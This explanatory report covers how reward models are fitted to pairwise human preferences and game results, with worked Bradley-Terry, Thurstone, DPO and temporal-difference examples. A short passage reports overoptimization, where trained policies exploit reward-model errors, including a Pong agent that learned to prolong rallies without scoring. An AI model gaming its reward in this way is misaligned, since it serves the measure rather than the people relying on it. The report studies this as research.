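# Learning reward models from pairwise preferences and game outcomes

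## What are a reward model, a preference judgment and a game outcome?

A reward model is a learned function that gives a number to an item, such as an answer to a question, a position in a board game or a few seconds of a robot's movement. A higher number means a better item. Programmers can fit this function to records of which of two items was better, which this report calls pairwise labels. A label is a preference judgment if it comes from a person's opinion, or from a language model acting as judge in a person's place. It is a game outcome if it comes from a game, where the rules determine who won, lost or drew. A vote for one summary over another and a win for White in chess look alike in a data file, and much the same mathematics turns both into scores, but the scores may not mean the same thing.

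### Why people learn a reward instead of writing one

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward is easy to define for a video game, because the game already counts points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder case of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula based on the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to express "clean table" in those terms. A designer can write a simpler formula that roughly fits, but the robot may then score well on it and leave the table dirty.

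Text has the same problem. Researchers long scored machine-written summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with human choices between pairs of summaries. ROUGE agreed with people about 57% of the time on summaries from the paper's weaker models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from its better ones.

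Demonstrations can also get around the problem, but they require someone who can do the task. It is hard for a person to control the joints of a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, though anyone can recognise a backflip. Christiano's team taught the robot to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. Having a person reward every action live would have been impractical, since this kind of training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of simulated experience. A learned reward can score all of that experience using a small amount of human judgment. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did.

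Asking annotators for comparisons instead of scores avoids the need for a private scale that stays the same from one item to the next and from one annotator to another. In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert gives the example of an annotator who can either rate a sentence about Paris 4 out of 5 or say which of two sentences about Paris is better. Christiano and colleagues report that people found it much easier to be consistent with comparisons than with absolute scores, but they give no consistency rates for either, so the claim rests more on experience than on measurement.

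"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also replaced the human judge with a program that knew the true reward, and fitted the reward model either to the program's comparisons or to its exact reward totals. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better. So part of the advantage of comparisons is unrelated to human error, and that part depends on the task.

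Comparisons are noisy too. When Stiennon and colleagues had their own researchers judge the same pairs of summaries, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Hired labellers, after a good deal of training and feedback, agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

### Reward now, value later

The basic vocabulary fits inside a thermostat, an example from Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook. The *state* is the situation, here the room temperature. The *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 whenever the temperature lies within two degrees of a target of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action; a sensible one heats the room whenever it is below 70. The *return* is the sum of rewards from now on, often with later rewards shrunk by a discount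 factor γ between 0 and 1. The *value function* V is the return to expect from a given state s if the program follows its policy π:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off, and that value is the undiscounted sum of rewards over ten readings. A room that starts at 65 reads 65, 66, 67, 68, 69, 70, then alternates between 69 and 70. The reward is 0 for the first three readings and 1 for each of the other seven, so the reward at 65 is 0 and the value is 7. A second room starts at 68 with a broken heater. Its reward is 1 at the first reading and 0 afterward, because it cools out of range and stays there, so its value is 1. The second room has the higher starting reward but a much lower value. A discount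 factor of 0.9 lowers the first room's value to about 3.8, which is still higher than the second room's.

A reward scores what happens now, while a value predicts what will follow under a particular policy. If the thermostat in the first room never switched its heater on, the value of 65 degrees would drop from 7 to 0, but the reward would not change.

Chess is an extreme case because every position before the end of the game has a reward of zero. Any useful score for one of these positions therefore has to be a value, which is a forecast of the result. Game programs compute this forecast with an evaluation function. One way to train the function is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate for one position towards the estimate for a later one.

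In the usual set-up for language models, as Lambert describes it, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is one action. The answer does not lead to a next prompt, and rewards are not discounted. The return is then just the one reward, so reward and value are the same for a finished answer, which is probably why people in this field use the words loosely. They still differ for a half-written answer. Stiennon and colleagues trained a policy that writes a summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gets a reward only at the end. They used a separate value network, which started as a copy of the reward model, to estimate along the way how the finished summary would score.

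Two relatives of the reward model also produce numbers partway through an answer. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* calls them outcome reward models and process reward models. An outcome reward model learns from examples with known right and wrong results to estimate the chance that an answer is correct, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. A value function can have the same architecture as an outcome reward model. The practical difference is that the outcome reward model is trained on fixed labels and the value function on the current policy's own returns.

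### What a pairwise label can compare

The simplest game outcome is the result of a match between two players. The score derived from such results is a rating of the player, which summarizes how they perform across all the positions that come up. A single result doesn't show which moves were good or bad, since winners also make bad moves and losers also make good ones.

A label can instead compare two positions, or two short stretches of play, so that the score applies to the situation or the behaviour, regardless of who produced it. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips, each one or two seconds long. The person picked one, called them equal, or declined to compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. Their reward model scores each moment, and a clip's score is the sum of those scores. The two clips generally began from different states, which the team admits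 makes the choices harder to interpret. For example, a viewer might prefer the robot that happened to be upright when the clip started.

Preference judgments for language models usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Each of Stiennon's labellers read a Reddit post and chose between two summaries of it. Training uses only the difference between the two summaries' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every summary of a given post would not change any prediction. These comparisons therefore do not show whether a good summary of one post deserves a higher score than a good summary of another. By convention, Stiennon's team set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero.

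Preference judgments and game outcomes can overlap. On Arena, a public website, users see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Each vote compares two answers, but the leaderboard ranks the models, as if they were chess players. A label on two answers can also come from a rule instead of a person's opinion. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean entirely in lowercase, where a few lines of code can check which answer complied. A rule can also label a pair made up of a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. Such labels are closer to game outcomes than to preference judgments, even though they compare text.

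### What people do with the score

Sometimes the ranking itself is the goal, as with chess ratings. A reward model can also select answers without changing the policy. In best-of-N, the program draws N answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Game programs use scores in search. They look some moves ahead, evaluate the positions they reach, and choose the move that leads to the best position if the opponent replies well.

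Reinforcement learning goes further, since it changes the policy itself. Stiennon and colleagues adjusted their summarizer to maximise

$$R(x,y) = r_{\theta}(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x. The second term is a penalty that grows as the new policy π makes a summary more probable than the original policy did. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the imitation training that produced the original.) The number β sets how strong the penalty is. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model had its training.

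The penalty matters because a reward model that ranks existing answers well enough can still be a poor target for training. An optimizer finds whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake. Stiennon's team varied β and asked people to judge the resulting summaries. A little optimization improved them, but more made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. This is usually called overoptimization. Christiano and colleagues saw another form of it in the video game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting new comparisons during training largely prevented such failures.

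### A short history

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. He wanted to measure qualities that can't be measured physically, such as the excellence of handwriting, by having people compare specimens in pairs and deriving a scale from their judgments. In *The Measurement of Value*, he later called the unit of that scale "frankly subjective", but pointed out that the results could still be checked for internal consistency. At about the same time as Thurstone's 1927 paper, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed a different model for paired contests. It had little influence until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). In this model, now called the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference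 between their scores, through an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. Arpad Elo's chess ratings use nearly the same mathematics, with a simple rule for updating a player's rating after each result. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) dates their official use in chess to the 1960s.

Christiano's team brought the Bradley–Terry model into modern reinforcement learning in 2017 and compared it with the Elo rating system. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. Human feedback beat the standard method in Enduro, a driving game, but in Qbert the program never got past the first level. Each human-feedback curve came from a single run, so small differences mean little. In 2020, Stiennon's team applied the idea to language at scale, using 64,832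 comparisons between summaries. People preferred the summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points.

Learned rewards are now used alongside automatic checks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program tests whether a mathematical answer is right or code runs, so no reward model is needed. Lambert, who helped to coin the term in 2024 with an open model called Tülu 3, describes this as the main area of innovation in training after the initial stage of text prediction, and treats human-preference training as one established component among several. Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs and only about ten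 thousand prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, relied more on checkable problems. Its main reinforcement-learning stage used them, and reward models for general preferences were added in a final round, alongside more checkable problems. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models with a great deal of reinforcement learning and then merging their skills into one model. Learned rewards are still used where no automatic check exists, as in the choice between two poems or two tones of voice. It is hard to know how much the leading commercial models still depend on them, since their makers do not publish their full training methods.

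## How is a reward model fitted to pairwise labels?

Fitting a reward model means finding scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. This requires a formula that turns two scores into a probability, and most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula.

### From win rates to scores

Give every item a positive strength u, and assume that the chance of item i beating item j equals i's share of their combined strength. An item of strength 3 then beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Reward models use the logarithm of the strength, r = ln u, which can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by i's strength leaves a function of the difference alone:

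$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{u_i}{u_i+u_j} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, so the difference between two items' scores equals the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose annotators compare three answers. A beats B in 3 of 4 comparisons, B beats C in 3 of 4, and nobody compares A with C. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a score gap of ln 3, about 1.10, in each pair. If B has a score of 0, then A has 1.10 and C has −1.10. The gap between A and C is 2 ln 3, or ln 9, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time.

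With more items, the win rates rarely fit together so neatly and the scores have to be a compromise. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which looks for the scores under which the actual labels would have been most probable. In practice, programmers minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over all pairs of a winner w and a loser l:

$$L(r) = -\sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial r_w}\left[-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)\right] = -\left(1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)\right)$$

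A result adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a 90% chance, and 2.30 if the model gave it a 10% chance. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the winner's and loser's scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, so each step of gradient descent raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. The lower the chance the model gave the result, the larger that amount is. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, describes this update as the observed result minus the predicted one.

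The three answers' scores start at 0, where the model predicts 2 wins in every 4 comparisons for each answer. A has won one more than predicted, so its score rises, and C has won one fewer, so its score falls. B has won one more than predicted against C and one fewer against A, so its score stays at 0. With a step size of 0.5, A's score rises from 0 to 0.50, 0.76 and then 0.89 as it approaches 1.10. Elo's rule does the same calculation one game at a time, with a fixed step size that chess players call the K-factor.

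The loss has no false minima where the search could get stuck. In 2004 the statistician David Hunter proved that, under simple conditions, another family of fitting algorithms reaches the best-fitting scores from any starting point. But those scores can still be very uncertain. One comparison provides information p(1 − p) about the gap between its two items, which is highest when they are equally likely to win. With four comparisons at p = 0.75, the standard error of the gap is about 1.15, larger than the gap itself. For A against C, the uncertainty of both gaps adds up, and lowering or raising the total gap by one standard error changes the predicted 90% to 64% or 98%.

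The model cannot represent some patterns of preference. If annotators preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in 3 of 4 comparisons, every answer would have four wins and four losses. The best fit would then give all three answers equal scores and predict 50% for every pair, even though each pair split 3 to 1.

### What the comparisons leave open

Adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so 101.10, 100 and 98.90 fit the example as well as 1.10, 0 and −1.10. The data cannot determine this constant, so it is set by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. The data do determine the scale of the scores, because doubling them would raise A's predicted win rate against B from 75% to 90%, which does not match the labels.

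If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of items, such as the summaries of two different Reddit posts, a different constant can be added to each group's rewards without changing how well they fit the labels.

A different problem arises with an item that always wins. Suppose A beats B in 4 of 4 comparisons. A score gap of 5 gives that record a probability of 97%, and a gap of 10 gives it more than 99.9%. A larger gap always fits better, so A's fitted score grows towards infinity. Finite best scores exist only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

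The standard remedy adds a penalty for large scores to the loss:

$$L_{\lambda}(r) = L(r) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$$

With λ = 1, four wins out of four produce a score gap of about 1.48 and a predicted win rate of 81%. With λ = 0.1, the same labels produce a gap of 3.18 and a win rate of 96%, so the size of an unbeaten item's lead depends heavily on the choice of λ. According to Stanford's course, the penalty is equivalent to assuming beforehand that scores are normally distributed around 0 with variance 1/λ. The penalty also fixes the free constant, since the sum of squares is smallest when the scores average zero.

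### From a table of scores to a function

Fitting a separate score to each answer is no use for training a language model. Each answer typically appears in only one comparison, which it either wins or loses, so without a penalty on large scores, its score would go to plus or minus infinity. This method also gives no score to an answer that nobody has written yet.

Statisticians had a way round this long before language models. Springall (1973), in *Response Surface Fitting Using a Generalization of the Bradley‐Terry Paired Comparison Model*, used paired comparisons to estimate how a subjective response varies with the conditions of an experiment, and applied the method to food testing. The score becomes a weighted sum of an item's measured features x:

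$$r_i = \sum_k \beta_k x_{ik}, \qquad P(i \succ j) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \beta_k (x_{ik}-x_{jk})\Big)$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two items' features. It estimates one weight per feature instead of one score per item, so it can score a new item that hasn't been compared with any other.

*Bradley-Terry Models in R*, a guide to software for these models, includes an example that treats citations between four journals as contests and uses a single feature, the country of origin. The fitted weight for an American journal is −1.273, so the model gives any American journal a 22% chance of beating any British one. A model that scores items only by their features can't distinguish items with identical features, so this one gives two journals from the same country even odds, whatever their records.

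A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a much more flexible function, which also learns its own features from the text. Write this function as r with parameters θ. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the loss keeps its form, and its gradient follows from the chain rule:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \quad \Delta = r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r), \qquad \nabla_\theta \ell = -(1-\sigma(\Delta))\left[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_c)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_r)\right]$$

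The model scores all answers with the same parameters, so a label on one pair can change the score of every other answer. This lets the model generalise from sparse comparisons. But if longer answers happen to win more often, the model can raise scores for length when something else caused the wins. Scores can also still grow without limit, because a network large enough to order all its training pairs correctly can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the scores in each pair. Stopping training early is one common way to prevent this.

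### Inside a language reward model

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the summarization system of Stiennon's team from scratch and documented the details that usually appear only in the code.

Huang's team started from a language model already fine-tuned to imitate human-written summaries. Such a model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and its last layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A reward model needs to output a single number instead, so the team attached a scalar head, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. The head's weights start out random, while the rest of the network starts with its fine-tuned weights.

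The input is a Reddit post, then a summary, then an end-of-sequence token, which marks where the text stops. The head computes a number at every token, but only the number at the end-of-sequence token counts as the score. These language models process text from left to right, so only the hidden state at the last position can reflect the complete summary. In one of the paper's examples, the numbers begin at −4.87, drop as low as −7.04 and finish at 0.65, which is the reward. The earlier numbers are meaningless because the training loss never applied to them.

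For each label, the same network scores the chosen and the rejected summary, and the loss depends on the difference between the two scores. Huang's team trained for one pass over 92,858 labelled pairs, in batches of 64. They then set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero, as Stiennon's team had done.

The end-of-sequence token is easy to mishandle. Programmers pad short texts with a filler token to make all texts in a batch equally long, and many use the end-of-sequence token as the filler. During fine-tuning, the software then ignores the real end tokens along with the filler, so the model never learns to stop. A summary with no end token also has no valid score, so in reinforcement learning every such summary gets a fixed reward of −1.

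On held-out pairs, the reward models reached a pairwise accuracy of 62.8% with 1 billion parameters, 66.9% with 2.8 billion and 68.9% with 6.9 billion. The test was hard because its summaries came from 241 pairings of sources, compared with 47 in the training data. Accuracy also varied widely between batches of labels. The smallest model scored 50.8% on one batch, which is about chance, and 77.1% on another.

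If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, accuracy would be 75% at a score gap of 1.10 and 90% at a gap of 2.20. Huang's team found that accuracy rose with the gap but did not match the predicted curve well. They suggest that the variety of the test pairs is responsible.

Huang and colleagues also report accuracy by annotator confidence, which labellers recorded as a number from 1 to 9. The largest model was right on 79.5% of pairs marked 1, about 58% to 59% of pairs marked 4 or 6, and 76.5% of pairs marked 9. The scale probably runs from a firm preference for one summary to a firm preference for the other, since accuracy falls towards the middle from both ends and no pairs marked 5 appear in the results. If so, the reward model does worst on the pairs over which people hesitated, as one would expect under the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues read 1 as very low confidence and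 could not explain the high accuracy there.

### What the logistic curve assumes about annotators

None of this explains why human choices should follow a logistic curve. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give a set of assumptions under which choices would follow this curve.

Every answer y to a prompt x has a fixed utility r(x, y), the same for everyone. Each annotator perceives this utility with a personal bias b added, and always picks the answer with the higher total. A given annotator is therefore perfectly consistent, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. Suppose finally that the difference between the biases for two answers follows the standard logistic distribution, independently for each comparison. A randomly drawn annotator prefers the first answer whenever the utility gap outweighs the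 bias in favour of the second:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = P(b_2 - b_1 < r_1 - r_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

With three answers, the difference in bias between every pair is logistic if each bias has a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, and all have the same spread. The difference between answers 1 and 3 is the sum of the differences between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3. The sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic, but these two differences are not independent, since both include the bias for answer 2.

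If the bias differences are normally distributed, the result is Thurstone's model, which replaces the logistic function σ with the cumulative normal distribution Φ. The probability is then Φ(r₁ − r₂). *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry families as the most commonly applied models for such data.

For close contests, the choice between the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's hardly matters. In the example with A, B and C, each gap is 0.67 on Thurstone's scale and 1.10 on Bradley–Terry's, but the predicted chance that A beats C is almost the same, at 91% and 90%. The models diverge when results are lopsided. If A beat B 95% of the time, and B beat C 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that C beats A about once in 360 comparisons, and Thurstone's about once in 2,000. Few preference datasets contain enough repeated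 comparisons to tell which prediction is more accurate.

Assuming one fixed utility is probably a bigger problem than the shape of the curve. Suppose half the annotators strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer detailed ones. A short and a detailed answer would each win half the time and get equal scores, just as if everyone had found them equally good. Assuming that biases have the same spread on every prompt causes a similar problem. When annotators can't follow two mathematical proofs and guess, their labels split almost evenly, and the model gives the proofs nearly equal scores.

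It is also doubtful that the labels are independent, because one annotator usually labels many pairs and applies the same tastes to all of them. Cattelan considers models that allow for dependent comparisons more realistic, but notes that numerical difficulties make them harder to use.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Even if annotators behaved exactly as assumed, a network might not recover their utilities. Sun and colleagues prove that it does, given enough data and some further conditions. In their setting, a fixed language model first turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of d numbers. The true utility is a smooth function of the embedding, and a separate network learns it from n comparisons. Apart from logarithmic factors and the depth of the network, the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks at least as fast as

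$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}}$$

where β measures how smooth the utility is, and α, between 0 and 1, is larger when fewer of the compared pairs have a nearly certain result. Over most of the embedding space, the differences between estimated scores then converge to the true differences.

The proof requires that the network grow with the data in a prescribed way, that training come close to the best possible fit, and that the embedding contain everything the utility depends on. The theorem doesn't cover retraining the whole language model along with the scalar head, which is what developers usually do and what Huang's team did. It also doesn't cover answers unlike those in the comparisons, such as those a policy starts to write once it optimises the score.

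The guaranteed rate is also extremely slow. With α and β both equal to 1 and an embedding of 100 numbers, halving the main term of the error bound takes about two quadrillion times as many comparisons, and language-model embeddings often have thousands of numbers. Real networks may learn far faster, since this is only an upper bound on the error, but the theorem would not explain why. It does show that the method can find the right answer given enough comparisons.

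Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound on regret, which is the true reward lost by picking the answer with the highest estimated score instead of the best answer. Their result covers the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, among others, and the bound is tighter when people have clear preferences. Without any assumption about clarity, the bound grows with the cube root of the squared error in the scores. In the limit of very clear preferences, it grows with the squared error itself. If the squared error is 0.001, the bound is 0.1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, ignoring constants. Clear preferences help because an inaccurate estimate still finds the best answer if that answer is far ahead.

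Luo's team assume a fixed list of possible answers and enough comparisons to connect them all. Their guarantee fails when some answers almost never appear in a comparison. A system that picks from a few standard replies could meet these conditions, but one that writes free text is unlikely to.

They also ran simulations with two possible answers to each prompt and 16,384 training comparisons. Regret fell as the networks became wider and deeper, then rose when they became too large, though a broad range of sizes did almost equally well. In another simulation, they replaced the preferences in 10% to 80% of the pairs with near coin flips, and regret increased with that share. The labels in these simulations came from the same models assumed in fitting the networks, so the results provide little evidence about how much ambiguous human labels matter.

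Sun's team recommend comparing answers that are close in utility, whereas Luo's team want pairs with a clear winner. Their advice seems opposite because they are measuring different things. Sun's team measure the size of the gap between two answers, and a near-certain result carries little information about that. The factor 1/(p(1 − p)) in their bound on the score error rises from 4 at even odds to 101 when one side wins 99% of the time. Luo's team measure which answer is better. A clear win is very good evidence of that, and picking the best answer requires no information about the size of the gap.

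### When the order is enough

Best-of-N also uses only the order of the scores. Squaring positive scores, or applying any other transformation that preserves their order, doesn't change which answer it picks. Sun and colleagues argue from this that the Bradley–Terry model is optional, because a reward model only has to be order-consistent, meaning that it ranks answers in the same order as their true utility.

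Sun's team instead trained an ordinary classifier to estimate the probability that an answer was chosen rather than rejected, ignoring which answers were paired. The log-odds of that probability are the score. This works with off-the-shelf classification software, and the team tried both boosted decision trees and neural networks.

In the example with A, B and C, suppose that each answer is compared equally often with each of the other two and that the Bradley–Terry predictions hold. A then wins 82.5% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 17.5%. The log-odds of these win rates are 1.55, 0 and −1.55. The gaps between adjacent answers have grown from 1.10 to 1.55, but the order is the same.

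The ranking of A and B stays the same because both answers face comparable opponents. If A had met only much stronger answers, it would have lost most of its comparisons, and the classifier could have ranked it below B. The Bradley–Terry loss accounts for the opponent's strength. The problem is less serious for language models, since two randomly drawn answers to the same prompt face the same kind of opponent. A classifier's scores can still mislead when used to compare answers to different prompts, because an average answer will usually lose if the other answers to its prompt are excellent.

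Sun's team also prove that, under strict conditions, a model that agrees with noisy labels must agree with the true order to some extent. With one choice of constants, the proof guarantees that a model orders at least 75% of pairs correctly if it matches 99.75% of the labels and the annotators are right at least 97% of the time. Huang's best reward model matched 69% of its held-out labels, so this kind of guarantee does not apply to it.

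Reinforcement learning needs more than the correct order of answers, because it maximises the average score. Suppose one policy's answers always score 1, while another's score 0 half the time and 3 the other half. The second policy has the higher average, 1.5. If a transformation lowers the 3 to 1.5, the order of the answers stays the same, but the second policy's average falls to 0.75, below the first's. The penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point also depends on the size of the scores. Sun's team used best-of-N in all of their more than 12,000 runs, which suits their argument but does not test reinforcement learning. The conference version of the paper, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), makes the same argument for order consistency.

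The Bradley–Terry formula does not require both answers to address the same prompt. Sun and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, answers to different prompts differ more in utility on average, so annotators label more of the pairs correctly. When the utility gap has a standard deviation of 1, about 67% of labels go to the better answer, and at a standard deviation of 3.2 about 84% do. Comparisons across prompts would also fix the separate constants that same-prompt data leave undetermined. This assumes that people can compare a recipe with a poem as reliably as they compare two recipes. Sun's team could not test that assumption because they used reward models as simulated annotators.

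### Ties, margins and ratings

Annotators sometimes find two answers equally good. The simplest treatment counts a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls the two scores together. Luo and colleagues mention two models that treat the tie as a third possible result, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and by Davidson (1970). Davidson's version, for example, adds a term to the strengths of the two items:

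$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{u_i u_j}}{u_i+u_j+\nu\sqrt{u_i u_j}}$$

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 1, two items of equal strength each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time.

Some annotators also record how much better the winner was. A developer can use this by subtracting a margin m from the score difference, so that the loss becomes −log σ(Δ − m), with a larger m for stronger preferences. A pair with a gap of 1 and a margin of 1 then has the same loss as a tied pair without a margin, and training continues to widen the gap. (Luo's condition about clear preferences, which they call a margin condition, describes the data and does not change the loss.)

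A reward model can be fitted to ratings of single answers instead of pairs. The network predicts the annotator's rating, and training minimises the squared error. This fixes the zero point and unit of the scale, but annotators have to use that scale consistently. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combine the two methods by putting two heads on the same network. One head is trained on chosen and rejected answers with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so both kinds of label shape the shared features, and they need not come from the same answers. Zhang's team prove that a high score from the Bradley–Terry head puts a lower limit on the average predicted rating, provided that the preferences and ratings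 broadly agree.

### The reward inside a policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy itself to the pairs, without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual objective, the reward minus β times the penalty for departing from the original policy π_ref. The policy π that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) times e^{r/β}, and solving for the reward gives

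$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers, like any other constant. What remains is the policy's implicit reward, which DPO puts into the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Huang and colleagues trained DPO and standard reward models on the same pairs in the same order, with β = 0.05. The implicit reward had lower accuracy on held-out pairs at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds. They suspect, among other causes, that it is harder to change many token probabilities than to adjust one scalar head. The arithmetic makes this plausible. For a predicted win rate of 75%, the implicit rewards must differ by 1.10, so the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one must grow by a factor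 of about 3.5 billion relative to the original policy. Spread over a summary of 32 tokens, the median length of the chosen summaries, that is roughly a doubling at every token.

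## How do game programs learn from who won?

A chess game produces one result after perhaps forty moves by each player. To train an evaluation function on that result, a programmer has to decide how much the result should change the estimate for each position. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls this the temporal credit assignment problem. The same problem comes up when a language model writes a long answer and gets one grade at the end.

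A program also has to play a whole game to get a single result. A win, draw or loss carries less than two bits of information, as Lai (2015) points out in *Giraffe*, a thesis about a chess program of that name.

### Three update rules

Write V(s_t) for the estimated chance of winning from the t-th position of a game, and θ for the parameters of the evaluation function. Count only the positions in which it is the program's turn, and let the result z be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Outcome regression moves every estimate towards the result:

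$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} \left[z - V_\theta(s_t)\right]\nabla_\theta V_\theta(s_t)$$

The term in brackets is the error. The gradient ∇V measures how the estimate changes with each parameter, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. This is ordinary supervised learning on the squared error, with the same label on every position of the game.

One-step temporal-difference (TD) learning replaces the result with the estimate for the next position:

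$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} \left[V_\theta(s_{t+1}) - V_\theta(s_t)\right]\nabla_\theta V_\theta(s_t), \qquad V_\theta(s_N) = z$$

Training one estimate on another is called bootstrapping. Only the last position before the end of the game has the true result as its target. Without that result, the function could value every position at 0.5 and match every target.

Arthur Samuel used an early form of TD learning in his checkers program in the 1950s. Richard Sutton formalized it in 1988 and added a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Temporal Difference Learning*. His rule, TD(λ), starts from the one-step TD errors d_j = V(s_{j+1}) − V(s_j). Each position's total error includes its own TD error and all the later ones, which shrink by a factor of λ per step:

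$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} \nabla_\theta V_\theta(s_t) \sum_{j=t}^{N-1}\lambda^{j-t} d_j$$

When λ = 0, only the first term of the inner sum remains, and the rule becomes one-step TD. When λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving z − V(s_t), and the rule becomes outcome regression. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver give the same rule in *TDLeaf(λ)*, but their formula has d_t in the inner sum where their λ = 1 case requires d_j.

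### One lost game

Suppose a program loses a game in which it estimated its winning chances at four successive turns as 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The three rules give these errors:

| Position | Estimate | Outcome regression | One-step TD | TD(λ), λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.64 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.20 |

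The last column is easiest to compute from the bottom up, because each entry is the position's own TD error plus 0.7 times the entry below it. For the third position, that is −0.5 + 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.64.

Outcome regression lowers all four estimates, and lowers the third most only because it was the highest. One-step TD applies most of the correction to the third position, because the estimate fell from 0.7 to 0.2 immediately afterwards. If the estimates were about right, the program blundered at that point. Lai gives TD's concentration of the error near the blunder as its main advantage in chess, where one blunder can lose a game in which every other move was good. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio, whereas outcome regression also lowers the estimates for the good positions.

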